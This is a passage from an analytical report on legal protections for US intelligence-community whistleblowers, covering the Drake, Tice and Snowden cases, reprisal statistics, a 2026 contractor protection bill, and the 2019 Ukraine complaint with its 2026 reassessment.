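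The finding does not cover Drake's further allegation that managers had stripped him of responsibilities in 2004 and 2005, soon after he began helping the auditors. Investigators did not examine this because they considered the events too old to investigate practically. The Government Accountability Project's *Sharp Criticism Follows Rejection of NSA Whistleblower's Retaliation Claim*, a press release from the group that represented him, objected that investigators had reviewed five months out of ten years. The earlier events were the most likely to show reprisal, because nobody had yet accused Drake of leaking.

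The test itself is also a problem. The officials who suspended Drake's clearance acted because the FBI was investigating him, and they could have known nothing about his work with the auditors even if, as Crane alleges, the inspector general's office had helped to put him under suspicion. The NSA says its security staff found Drake by investigating the newspaper articles. That account is simpler and may well be right, but the office that accepted it was the one Crane accused.

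### Tice and the committees that could not listen

Russell Tice, another former NSA employee, wanted to tell the intelligence committees in the mid-2000s about what he called "probable illegal conduct" by the agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Would-Be NSA Whistleblower Can’t Get Congress’ Attention* reports that the Senate committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, did not reply, and that House committee staff met Tice but concluded that neither they nor any member of the committee had the clearances to hear his complaint.

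The obstacle was that his information concerned Defense Department special access programmes. The government divides its most sensitive work into compartments to limit what a single spy or careless official can reveal. It admits people to each compartment separately, so someone with the highest clearance may know nothing about a particular programme.

Compartments are a sensible precaution against spies, but they can stop a committee from hearing a complaint. The executive branch largely controls who has access to a compartment, so officials responsible for a programme can influence which members of Congress hear about its faults. A committee can hardly ask for access to a programme it doesn't know exists, and the complainant can't explain why it should ask without revealing something about the programme. In 1998 the House committee deliberately removed agency heads' power to block a disclosure,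 but a short access list can still block one without any official refusing it.

The NSA told Tice in a letter that he had "every right to petition Congress". It also said that the intelligence committees were not cleared for his information and that he must not give them anything classified without prior coordination. The agency said he should first go through an inspector general and get security directions from the Secretary of Defense, as the 1998 Act required of serving staff.

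The letter did leave Tice a route, since the Secretary of Defense could have arranged for one or two members of each committee to enter the compartment and hear him. But Tice would have had to rely on the head of the department whose programmes he wanted to report. Because Roberts stayed silent and the House staff lacked access, neither committee heard the substance of his complaint at that stage, so neither could act on it. Tice had already left the NSA, so he cannot have lost his job there because of the attempt.

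### Did Snowden have a lawful channel?

Snowden was working at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing the documents he had taken. He has said that he tried to raise concerns internally and gave up for fear of reprisal. He has also argued that, as a contractor, he had no right to whistleblower protection.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) found no evidence for Snowden's claim to the European Parliament that he had reported problematic programmes to more than ten officials. He had complained to the CIA's inspector general years earlier, about training and management. In April 2013, when he had already been removing documents for months, he emailed the NSA's lawyers to ask whether a training course wrongly gave executive orders the same rank as statutes.

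The committee did not speak to Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid interfering with a possible prosecution. It relied instead on intelligence officials who had read reports of interviews with his colleagues. A search like this could have missed an informal conversation, but a formal complaint to an inspector general or a committee should have left some record.

In *House Intel Claim that Snowden Had Whistleblower Protection Is False and Misleading*, the whistleblower lawyer Colapinto (2016) criticized the committee's published summary for implying that the 1998 Act protected people who used it. The following rules on whistleblower protection applied in June 2013.

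| Rule | Application to an NSA contractor's employee | Protection against reprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 | It let the employee report an urgent concern to Congress through an inspector general. | None that the employee could enforce, though the employee could report reprisal to the committees. |
| Defense Department Regulation 5240.1-R, from 1982 | It required the employee to report questionable intelligence activities. | It told senior leaders to ensure that nobody suffered for such a report. |
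| Section 2409 of Title 10, before its July 2013 amendment | It covered reports of legal violations related to a Defense Department contract. | It barred reprisal for reports to Congress, inspectors general and certain other officials. |
| Presidential Policy Directive 19, from 2012 | The intelligence agencies had not yet implemented it, according to Colapinto. | It created no right that a person could enforce in court. |

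Snowden had a lawful route, contrary to his claim, because the 1998 Act gave him the same choice of three inspectors general as any NSA employee. He was closer to the truth about protection from reprisal. The full review concedes that the Act does not explicitly prohibit reprisals, and points instead to "a measure of informal source protection by Congress". It also says that Section 2409 "likely" covered him, but acknowledges that he had made no claim related to a contract. The remaining protection was the 1982 regulation, an instruction to officials. The committee cites a whistleblowing official in the ICIG's office who believed the regulation would have helped to shield Snowden, but the review identifies no way for a contractor to enforce it.

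Colapinto mistakenly argued that Congress had already stripped intelligence contractors of their protection under Section 2409 by the time Snowden came forward. The committee points out that this change took effect only in July 2013, after the leaks.

Even with full protection, Snowden might not have had a complaint that anyone had to forward, because the Act excludes policy disagreements. The committee writes that Snowden generally disagreed with NSA surveillance "on policy and constitutional grounds", and some of the programmes he exposed operated under a surveillance statute that Congress had passed. An inspector general could have treated his objection as a policy dispute or as an allegation that the NSA was violating the Constitution. The committee faults him for not using the Act but does not say how an inspector general should have classified what he knew.

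Crane believed that Snowden avoided the inspector general because he had seen what happened to Drake. Snowden himself said that taking evidence of truly serious wrongdoing to an inspector general is often a mistake (quoted in Common Dreams, 2016). But the House Intelligence Committee received "dozens" of complaints a year, some through the 1998 Act and some from people who approached it directly, its spokesman told The Intercept (*House Intelligence Panel Gets Dozens of Whistleblower Complaints Every Year*, 2016). This shows that staff were willing to complain, but not how often the committee acted or what happened to those who complained.

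Going to the press forced Snowden to give up his life in the United States, where he faces criminal charges. He flew to Hong Kong and then to Russia, which granted him asylum. The committee says he removed about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to anyone's privacy, and puts the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A complaint to an inspector general would have required only a small fraction of that material and kept it among people with security clearances.

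The July 2013 amendment to Section 2409 left NSA contractors who had a grievance with less protection than Snowden had. Congress extended the section to subcontractors and expanded the list of officials who could receive a report, but it excluded everyone working for a contractor of an intelligence agency. It did not pass a law to address the gaps in their protection until 2018.

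## Protection against reprisal and its record since 2012

Since 2012, intelligence staff who report wrongdoing through official channels have had specific protection against reprisal, or punishment for a protected disclosure. It came first from a presidential directive and then from statutes, which Congress extended to contractors in 2018. None of these rules gives an employee a right to sue. Inspectors general investigate the claims, and agency heads decide the remedy. In a count of complaints at six agencies from 2010 to 2016, one complaint in 190 succeeded.

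### What the rules forbid

In 2010, Congress included some general protection for whistleblowers in the act that created the ICIG. DeVine notes that this protection came with no guidance on how to apply it. In October 2012 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), which barred reprisal in specific terms and told agencies how to handle complaints. A later President could have withdrawn the directive, but in 2014 Congress wrote its main protections into statute.

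| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| PPD-19 (2012) | Reprisal through a person's job or access to classified information | Intelligence agency staff and, for access decisions, other federal employees with clearances |
| Section 3234 of Title 50 (2014) | Reprisal through personnel decisions, such as dismissal, demotion, reassignment or a poor appraisal | Intelligence agency staff, except those of the FBI, which has its own rules |
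| Section 3341(j) of Title 50 (2014) | Reprisal through a decision on a security clearance or access to classified information | Federal employees with clearances |
| Amendments to both sections (2018) | The same kinds of reprisal | Employees of contractors |

These rules protect more reports than employees can send to Congress under the 1998 procedure. They protect an analyst who tells a supervisor about gross waste, for example, even if the waste is not an urgent concern and no committee hears of it.

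Congress passed the 2018 amendments as part of an act renewing the surveillance law behind some of the programmes that Snowden had exposed. Under them, a contractor in Snowden's position today would have the explicit protection that he lacked in 2013. But Section 3234 has no enforcement procedure of its own. It leaves enforcement to the President, who in practice relies on the procedures that PPD-19 created.

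### One claim from complaint to remedy

Suppose an NSA analyst tells the agency's inspector general that a contractor is charging for work it never did. Three months later, her manager moves her to a lesser post and cancels a bonus. She believes this is punishment for her report.

She can take the claim to the same inspector general. Poulsen (2018) explained in the Daily Beast article *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation* that PPD-19 requires each agency's inspector general to investigate such complaints. In practice, the office first decides whether a complaint deserves a full investigation, and many complaints don't get one.

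If the office does investigate, it asks whether her report contributed to the manager's decision. The timing of the decision can help her show that it did, as can evidence that the manager knew about the report. Drake's claim failed on the question of what the officials knew.

Even if she proves the connection, the NSA has a defence. As DeVine described the law in 2024, an agency escapes liability if it shows "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely than not, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The manager might say that a reorganisation had already made her post unnecessary. An agency usually has a reason like this on file, and the analyst may not have access to the records that would disprove it.

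If an inspector general upholds the claim, only the head of the agency can restore the analyst to the position she would have held and award back pay. If the inspector general rejects the claim, the analyst can ask the ICIG for an external review, which the ICIG may grant or refuse. If the ICIG grants it, three inspectors general from other agencies examine the case and may disagree with the first office.

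This panel is the best safeguard in the system because its members do not work for the agency the analyst is accusing. But it can only recommend a remedy. Under PPD-19, the agency head must consider the recommendation and reply within 90 days, but need not follow it. Congress wrote the panels into law in December 2019 without making their recommendations binding. The NSA's director would therefore make the final decision on whether to compensate her.

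A case at the NSA shows that a panel's finding may not be final. In 2016 a panel concluded that George Ellard, then the agency's inspector general, had retaliated against an employee of his own office, and the NSA's director proposed to dismiss him. Ellard appealed, and the Defense Department reportedly overturned the finding. The panel was independent enough to rule against a fellow inspector general, but the final decision still belonged to the NSA's parent department.

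### Why a clearance matters more than a job title

If the manager had only demoted the analyst, she would still have a salary and could apply for other posts. If the NSA revoked her clearance, she could do almost no work there, and few intelligence contractors could employ her. The agency could then dismiss her for lacking a clearance her post requires, without proving any misconduct. Officials can also do serious damage without revoking her clearance, by suspending her access while they look into a concern, because she cannot do classified work until they finish.

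A clearance decision is also the hardest kind of reprisal to challenge. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of his criminal record, and then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissal.

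The Court ruled 5 to 3 that the board could check whether the job really required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the Navy had been right to deny the clearance. The majority reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, and that outsiders without the relevant expertise are badly placed to second-guess it. The majority also relied on the President's constitutional authority over national security information. On this view, nobody has a right to a clearance, and officials may refuse one because of a doubt they could never prove.

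Lower courts have extended this reasoning to many claims of discrimination and retaliation. To decide whether a security concern was a pretext, a judge would normally have to ask whether it was justified, which *Egan* does not allow. Courts can still hear some constitutional claims, and the federal appeals court in Washington has allowed a narrow type of case against colleagues who knowingly gave false information to security officials. Neither exception would do much to help an analyst whose manager reported a real but trivial lapse.

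In *Egan*, the Court said that judges are reluctant to intervene in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". When Congress prohibited retaliatory clearance decisions in Section 3341(j), enacted in 2014, it did not authorise judicial review. Instead, it let an employee appeal within the agency and then seek review under the DNI. It also required agencies hearing these appeals to give the "utmost deference" to the agency's own assessment of the security threat.

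There is a serious case for keeping judges out of decisions about access. Restoring the wrong person's access could expose an informant, and the evidence against that person may be too sensitive to share with them. But this case is stronger for deciding whether someone is a security risk than for deciding why officials acted against them. Courts routinely decide whether an employer's stated reason was the real one, and federal judges already handle classified evidence in criminal trials. Congress could let a court ask whether officials treated a whistleblower more harshly than colleagues with similar records, without giving it a general power to decide who is trustworthy.

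Many private-sector whistleblowers are much better protected. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an employee of a publicly traded company who suffers retaliation for reporting suspected securities fraud first complains to the Labor Department. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee can start again in federal court and ask for a jury. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, a heavier burden than the one DeVine describes for intelligence agencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the employee does not have to prove retaliatory intent.

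The possibility of a jury trial also gives a company a reason to settle early, because it might otherwise have to open its files and explain itself to a jury. An intelligence agency has much less to fear from a claim that its own director will resolve. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would give AI workers a route to court similar to the one in Sarbanes-Oxley.

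### How often employees win

The figure of one in 190 comes from a draft report that the ICIG's office prepared in 2017 and did not publish. Poulsen obtained the draft's findings and reported that the office had halted the work. According to the Whistleblowers Blog, an advocacy site that called the protections "a hoax", six intelligence agencies received 190 allegations of reprisal from 2010 to 2016. Their inspectors general investigated 61 and found 57 unsubstantiated. They upheld one, at the Defense Intelligence Agency, after 742 days.

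The offices never investigated 129 of the complaints, about two-thirds of the total, so most complainants received no ruling on the merits. Of the 58 investigations with a reported result, one, or a little under 2%, ended in the complainant's favour. Three other investigations may still have been open. PEN America, which campaigns for free expression, was therefore not quite accurate when it summarised this record as the government ruling against 99% of the complainants.

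The period also makes it hard to judge PPD-19. The count starts almost three years before President Obama signed the directive, and agencies then needed time to put it into effect, so some of the 190 people complained when they had hardly any specific protection. The published totals combine the earlier and later years.

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the ICIG and the inspectors general of the CIA, the NSA and three other Defense Department intelligence agencies. Together these offices received 5,794 complaints and opened 960 investigations in the two years to September 2018. The figures cover every sort of wrongdoing, from false timesheets to reprisal, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate for whistleblowers.

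GAO reported that by August 2019 the offices had closed 873 of the 960 investigations, with each office's average ranging from 113 to 410 days. The 87 still open had lasted an average of 589 days. Delay hurts complainants most when they have lost access to classified information and cannot work in the meantime. GAO made 23 recommendations, including that offices set targets for timeliness, improve their quality checks and make sure people who allege reprisal receive the notifications they are due.

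The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2025 records eight closed investigations into alleged retaliation. In one, the office found that two employees, one of them senior, had punished a colleague for protected disclosures. They had reassigned the colleague, withdrawn the colleague's appointment to oversee a contract and cancelled a cash award. In the other seven, the office cleared ten employees, eight of them senior.

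The NSA's rate of one in eight is not directly comparable with the one in 190, because the NSA's figure covers only completed investigations, while the 190 includes complaints that an office dismissed at the start. The nearest comparison is with the one success in 58 investigations. Even then, eight cases are too few to show a trend, since a single different result would have doubled the rate or reduced it to zero. The NSA office also lists 36 disciplinary decisions arising from all its work, but does not say whether any concerned the two employees who retaliated or whether their colleague got the award back.

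A low success rate for reprisal claims would not be surprising if most claims were weak. People who expect to be disciplined have a reason to file a complaint first, and an honest employee can mistake an ordinary bad appraisal for retaliation. Some complaints are personal grievances, which the rules do not protect. If an inspector general upheld every claim, managers could not discipline employees who had called the hotline, even for legitimate reasons.

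Weak investigations would produce the same low rate. An investigator might accept a manager's denial without checking it, or accept a reason recorded only after the disclosure. The ICIG's draft report favoured this explanation. According to The Daily Beast, it concluded that complainants had a "minimal chance" of success without a review process that followed the legal standards for reprisal cases. It also found that appeals to outside panels almost never happened. This is fairly strong evidence because it came from insiders who had examined how the agencies handled the cases, but the draft was unfinished and the agencies had no chance to answer a published version.

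The NSA Office of the Inspector General, however, reports that the CIA's inspector general reviewed its investigations for the year to November 2024 and found that its procedures met professional standards. Such a review can catch missing interviews or poor record-keeping, but it does not retry individual cases, and the reviewers were fellow inspectors general, whose own offices face the same criticism.

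Both causes are probably at work, but it is impossible to tell from the published numbers how much each contributes. To separate them, someone outside the agencies would have to reopen a random sample of rejected complaints, including those never investigated, and see how many should have succeeded. Congress could ask GAO to do this. Until someone does, an employee deciding whether to report has good reason to expect that a reprisal claim would be slow and would probably fail, even if the original report was correct.

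### The contractor bill of 2026

Employees of most federal contractors can take a reprisal complaint to court, which intelligence staff cannot do. Two statutes, one for defence and space contracts and one for the rest of the government, let them complain first to the relevant agency's inspector general. If the agency denies relief, or has not acted after 210 days, they can sue the contractor and have a jury decide. The defence statute was formerly Section 2409, which the House Intelligence Committee cited in Snowden's case. Both statutes make an exception for intelligence work.

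The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would remove that exception, at least in the form the Senate approved. The Senate passed a first version, S. 874, on 29 April 2026 (GovInfo, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, 2026), and a second, S. 4631, by unanimous consent on 21 May. The text of the second bill in the Congressional Record (2026) deletes the exceptions and names elements of the intelligence community in its definition of a "protected individual". The definition oddly lists these agencies as though they were contractors, but with the exceptions gone, people who work for the agencies' contractors would fall under the ordinary rules.

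S. 4631 would change those rules in other ways too:

- It would protect people who refuse an order that would require them to break a law related to a contract or grant.
- Executive branch officials would have no authority to ask a contractor to carry out a reprisal, and an official who did so could face discipline.
- No employment contract could waive the right to sue or send the dispute to compulsory arbitration.

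The second change addresses a problem specific to contractors. An agency official who wants to remove a contractor's employee can tell the company that the person is no longer welcome on the project, and a company that depends on the agency's business will usually comply.

It is less clear whether the House agrees about intelligence contractors. House Oversight Democrats (2025) published a draft in August 2025 that named the Defense Department's intelligence agencies. The House passed its own bill, H.R. 5578, on 20 July 2026. The National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) describes both chambers' bills as ending the intelligence exemption, but FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reports that the House bill does not cover intelligence contractors. FedManager is probably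 right, because it identifies this as a difference between the bills, while the Center, which supports the legislation, describes the two together.

On 30 November the House took up the Senate's S. 4631. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), Glenn Grothman, the Wisconsin Republican managing the bill, said a housing department watchdog had found that gaps in protection discouraged contractors from coming forward. The bill passed a voice vote, but Grothman then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the final decision. Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) listed a 1 December vote on the bill "as amended". The Senate would have to agree to any amended version before it could go to the President. If the amendment substitutes the House's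 language, intelligence contractors could lose the protection that the Senate voted to give them.

The bill could also matter to the engineer with the alarming test logs. An AI company that holds a federal contract is a contractor under these statutes, whether or not it does intelligence work. The statutes protect reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and S. 4631 does not expressly require the danger to arise from the contract. An engineer fired for warning a member of Congress or an inspector general about a commercial model might therefore be able to take the case to a jury. The engineer would have to show that the danger was specific, which is difficult when the fear concerns what a model might do later. The bill would not lift the restrictions on classified or export-controlled material.

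Even the Senate's version would leave *Egan* in place for contractors who need a clearance. Suppose the NSA revokes a contractor's clearance after she reports fraud, and her company dismisses her because she can no longer do the work. She could sue the company, but it would answer that it had no choice, and the jury would probably not be allowed to consider whether the NSA had a good reason for revoking the clearance.

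## The 2019 Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 an intelligence employee used the urgent-concern procedure to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it to Congress within the seven days the statute allowed. Atkinson then told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed. They received it more than three weeks after the deadline, and it led to Trump's first impeachment.

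### From the complaint to the impeachment inquiry

The complaint concerned a call on 25 July between Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. According to the Justice Department, the complainant had heard from White House officials that Trump asked Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden, a potential rival in the 2020 election, and Biden's son Hunter. Trump also reportedly wanted Ukrainian investigators to meet his personal lawyer, Rudolph Giuliani, and the Attorney General, William Barr. About a dozen officials had listened to the call, but the complainant did not. According to the complaint, White House officials had also moved the transcript to a computer system reserved for highly sensitive intelligence programmes.

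Atkinson's office received the complaint on 12 August and took the full 14 days to review it. On 26 August the Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) sent it to Maguire with a letter in which he concluded that it was an urgent concern and appeared credible. In an excerpt published in Valley Voice's *Summary of Atkinson's Letter Concerning Whistleblower* (2019), Atkinson acknowledged that the complainant had not witnessed the call and showed signs of "an arguable political bias" in favour of a rival candidate. He wrote that other information from his review supported the allegation.

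Maguire had until 2 September to forward the complaint. His office instead asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether he had to. According to DeVine, the White House Counsel's Office told Maguire that much of the complaint fell under executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep some communications confidential. On 3 September the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the statute did not require him to forward the complaint.

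Six days later Atkinson told the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee that he had received a credible and urgent complaint and that Maguire had not forwarded it (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019). He did not say what the complaint was about. He believed Maguire was acting in good faith, but pointed out that the DNI had previously forwarded even complaints that the ICIG did not consider urgent.

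The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, wrote to Maguire the next day to ask about the complaint. On 13 September the DNI's office replied that no statute required disclosure and that the complaint contained potentially privileged communications, which the DNI could not release on his own authority (ODNI, 2019).

Atkinson had meanwhile asked Maguire for security directions, so that the complainant could approach the committees directly, and for permission to tell the committees at least the general subject. In a second letter, on 17 September, the Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) reported that he had received neither and that he and Maguire were at an "impasse". By giving no directions, Maguire closed the direct route. ODNI's position was that this route, like the duty to forward, applied only to urgent concerns.

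The House Intelligence Committee (2019) published both letters on 19 September. Schiff said the committee still did not have the complaint and did not know whether press reports about its contents were accurate. On 24 September, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry. Trump then decided to release the White House's record of the call, the complaint and Atkinson's first letter to Maguire, and all three were public by 26 September. The House impeached him in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

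### Whether the call was an intelligence activity

At the time, an urgent concern had to relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" within the DNI's responsibility and authority. The Justice Department's opinion focused on these words. The President is not a member of the intelligence community as Congress defined it, and a diplomatic call does not gather or analyse intelligence. Elsewhere in the same body of law, "intelligence activities" means work that the intelligence agencies do. The opinion accepted that an outsider's conduct could sometimes qualify, such as defrauding an intelligence agency or conspiring with one of its employees. But it said the ICIG's job was to "watch the watchers", not to investigate the foreign threats that the agencies monitor.

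The DNI leads the intelligence agencies' work against foreign interference in American elections, and Trump had ordered the DNI to report on such interference after each federal election. Atkinson therefore thought that a President who asked a foreign government for help against an opponent had created a problem within the DNI's authority.

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which represents inspectors general across the government, sided with Atkinson in a letter on 22 October. The dozens of inspectors general who signed it called the opinion "wrong as a matter of law and policy", according to Law & Crime's *IG Handling FISA Probe, Others Blast OLC*. They warned of a "chilling effect" on future whistleblowers and asked the department to reconsider, Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019) reported. They also argued that moving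 the transcript might have been a misuse of an intelligence system, a point Atkinson had not made.

The Justice Department had the better argument on whether the call met the definition of an urgent concern. The statute required a connection with how an intelligence activity was funded, run or carried out, and Atkinson did not identify an activity that the call had affected in any of these ways. The closest he came was to suggest, without developing the point, that Trump's suspension of security aid to Ukraine might affect the DNI's intelligence budget. The statute's words "relating to" are broad, and a request for foreign interference would certainly interest the officials who track it, but on Atkinson's broader reading, almost any official's misconduct with a foreign government could have been an urgent concern.

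The argument about the computer system fits the definition more easily, since it concerns how officials ran a system for intelligence secrets. In its reply of 25 October, the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) objected that nobody had identified a rule against using the system in this way. This objection is weak because the definition also covers a serious "problem" or "abuse" that breaks no rule. Its other objections, that Atkinson had not assessed this allegation and that Maguire had testified that the White House's handling of its transcripts was outside his authority, were stronger.

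The inspectors general had a better case on who should have decided the question. Under the statute, the DNI only had to forward what the ICIG sent, with any comments, and had nothing to decide. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that the statute did not expressly let the ICIG decide what was urgent either, and that every official must check whether a law applies before acting under it. That principle is reasonable in general, but Maguire could have forwarded the complaint and put his legal objection in the comments. Instead, the executive branch resolved a doubtful question in a way that kept the complaint from its own oversight committees in Congress.

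CNN's *Acting Intel Chief Testifies About Whistleblower Complaint* (2019) reports Maguire's testimony that his office had forwarded all earlier complaints, urgent or not, because they involved members of the intelligence agencies. That practice does not establish that the law required forwarding. *Interfering with the Watchman* (2020), a law review article, argues that the opinion undermined the disclosure process and has no support in the department's 1996 opinion, which had led Congress to create the procedure. Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what is urgent.

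The Justice Department also said that a credible allegation of crime outside the intelligence agencies should go to its own prosecutors, and officials referred this complaint to them. But the complaint mentioned Barr, who ran the department. The prosecutors found no campaign-finance violation and took no further action. Even if they were right, they decided only whether anyone had committed a crime, while Congress could also consider whether the President had abused his office.

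### Why Congress received it anyway

Atkinson disagreed with the Justice Department but accepted that its conclusion bound him, so he did not send the complaint to Congress. He relied instead on the ICIG's separate duty to tell the committees about unresolved disputes with the DNI, which applies whether or not a complaint is an urgent concern.

The Office of Legal Counsel itself acknowledged that Atkinson's notice began negotiations with Congress that "led directly" to Trump's decision to release the documents. It also said that Maguire had supported giving the notice, so Atkinson did not have to defy him. But the statute would have required Atkinson to report the dispute even if Maguire had objected.

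The committee might have learned of the complaint without Atkinson, since journalists were reporting on the matter and the complainant had already contacted the committee's Democratic staff. But his letters were more useful than a tip or a news story, because in them a Trump appointee stated on the record that he considered the complaint credible and that the DNI was withholding it. Schiff could publish the letters and question Maguire about them in public.

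The notice's effect also depended on who received it. Schiff's party controlled the House and had a political interest in pursuing a complaint against Trump. Russell Tice, by contrast, had received no reply from the Senate committee's chairman. Atkinson also had no power to release the complaint itself. If Trump had insisted on executive privilege, the committees might have known for months that a complaint existed without being able to read it.

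An independent inspector general could make withholding the complaint politically damaging, but could not force its release. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be an internal reporting office with the right to tell an outside body that management was withholding a warning, even if the office could not reveal the warning's contents.

### What it cost the complainant and Atkinson

The complainant had tried to remain anonymous. DeVine explains that the laws protecting a complainant's identity bind the inspector general who handles the complaint, but not journalists or members of Congress who learn the name. Some conservative outlets published a name, and at a Trump rally in November 2019, Senator Rand Paul urged reporters to print it. During the impeachment trial in January 2020, Paul submitted a question that contained a name, and Chief Justice John Roberts declined to read the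 question aloud.

It was also unclear whether the law protected the complainant from reprisal. Maguire personally promised that there would be none, but Atkinson objected that this was no substitute for legally enforceable protection. The ICIG's own statute protects people who report on activities under the DNI's authority, and the Justice Department had just concluded that this complaint did not concern such activities. The Office of Legal Counsel answered that other laws still applied, including Section 3234, which covers an intelligence employee who reports any suspected violation of federal law to the ICIG. This was probably correct, though the complainant could not have enforced that protection in court.

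Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020, two months after the acquittal, saying he no longer had full confidence in him. The dismissal raised concerns about presidential interference with independent watchdogs (Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump's 2019 impeachment*). Trump had to give the committees notice and reasons, but the law did not define what counted as a good reason. An ICIG could therefore report a dispute to Congress without the DNI's consent, but the President still had discretion to dismiss them.

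### The 2026 reassessment

On 24 March 2026 the House Intelligence Committee, by then under Republican control, voted to release transcripts of Atkinson's two closed hearings in September and October 2019. It published them on 13 April after a security review, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson* (2026). The same day the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, released notes from Atkinson's investigation and accused him of advancing a false story for political reasons.

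ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) lists the office's objections. Atkinson's team interviewed only four people: the complainant, a colleague who had been one of the complainant's sources, and two character references. None had first-hand knowledge of the call. The colleague spoke of having to "read between the lines". The complainant was a registered Democrat who had worked with Biden on Ukraine, and the colleague had helped write the 2017 intelligence assessment of Russian election interference, which Gabbard considers fraudulent. Atkinson knew a record of the call existed but never asked for it.

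Atkinson had already told Maguire in August 2019 that the complainant was not a direct witness and might be biased. But the notes show that Atkinson's supporting evidence was also second-hand, and so thinner than the phrase "other information" suggested. He also testified that he had never considered the complainant politically biased, which is hard to reconcile with his own letter.

A more serious criticism is that the inspector general did not ask for the record of the call, which was the best evidence available. But he had 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and he would have had to get the record from the White House. He told the committee that he had not investigated whether the alleged events took place. The record, which the White House later released, confirmed that Trump had asked Zelenskyy to look into the Bidens and had referred him to Giuliani and Barr.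 The complaint's central factual claim was right, although whether Trump's request amounted to improper pressure remained in dispute.

The complainant's contact with the committee's Democratic staff is also a fair concern. Atkinson's investigators had asked who else knew about the disclosure, but the complainant did not mention the staff until October. The Washington Examiner's *Whistleblower contacted Democrats before filing Trump complaint that led to first impeachment* reports that Atkinson testified his office had not looked into such contacts before finding the complaint credible. He should have had the information when he assessed possible bias. The omission reflects badly on the complainant's candour but does not change what Trump said on the call.

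Two of ODNI's current claims conflict with documents from 2019. The office now says that Atkinson ignored Maguire when he informed the House committee on 9 September. In its own letter of 13 September, it said that Atkinson had consulted the office first. ODNI also now says that Atkinson then sent the complaint to Congress against the Justice Department's advice, but the committee still did not have the complaint on 19 September.

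The law never required complainants to have first-hand knowledge. The idea that it did came from the ICIG's own May 2018 complaint form. McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019), three House Republican leaders, quoted the form's statement that the office needed reliable, first-hand information to find a complaint credible. Canaparo and Jipping (2019) concluded in *What's Going On in the Intelligence Community IG Office?* that Atkinson had broken his office's policy and could not lawfully have treated the complaint as credible.

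But the only statutory test is whether a complaint "appears credible", and a form cannot add a condition that Congress left out. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Statement on Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2019) makes the same point. Requiring first-hand knowledge would also exclude many useful reports, because staff often hear of a problem from a colleague and lack the access to confirm it.

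The office later removed the wording, and critics accused it of changing the rules for this complainant. But the complainant had used the old form, as the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence watchdog defends handling of whistleblower complaint* reported. The office still handled the matter badly. Republican senators complained in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2019) that Atkinson could not explain how the wording had got into the form.

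Gabbard's office also asked the Justice Department to consider criminal investigations. Fox News, which reviewed the referrals, quotes them as concerning "possible criminal activity" described in Atkinson's two briefings to the committee. When asked which laws anyone might have broken, Gabbard said she would leave that to the department's lawyers. CNN asked Atkinson for comment, but its report includes no response from him. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that nobody had committed misconduct and that the referral would deter future whistleblowers. Warner (2026), in *Warner Statement on Gabbard's Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower*, called the referral apparent retaliation of a kind that Gabbard had promised the Senate under oath to prevent.

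By June, Bill Pulte was acting Director of National Intelligence, according to *Lawmakers warn acting DNI against workforce shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Crosscheck's *Do Declassified Memos Challenge Key 2019 Impeachment Testimony?* (2026) found that the newly released records concerned peripheral facts, not the main impeachment charges. On 18 November, more than seven years after the complaint was filed, it was still unclear whether the Justice Department would act on the referral, and the complainant could not rule out prosecution.

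## The 2025 complaint about the Director of National Intelligence

An intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard almost a year before she reopened the 2019 case. The ICIG's office had the completed complaint on 21 May 2025. On 6 June the employee asked for the security directions needed to contact the intelligence committees directly. Only Gabbard, as DNI, could give those directions. The Gang of Eight gained access to the complaint on 2 February 2026, 241 days after that request. Three weeks later the employee still had not received the directions.

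### From the hotline to the Gang of Eight

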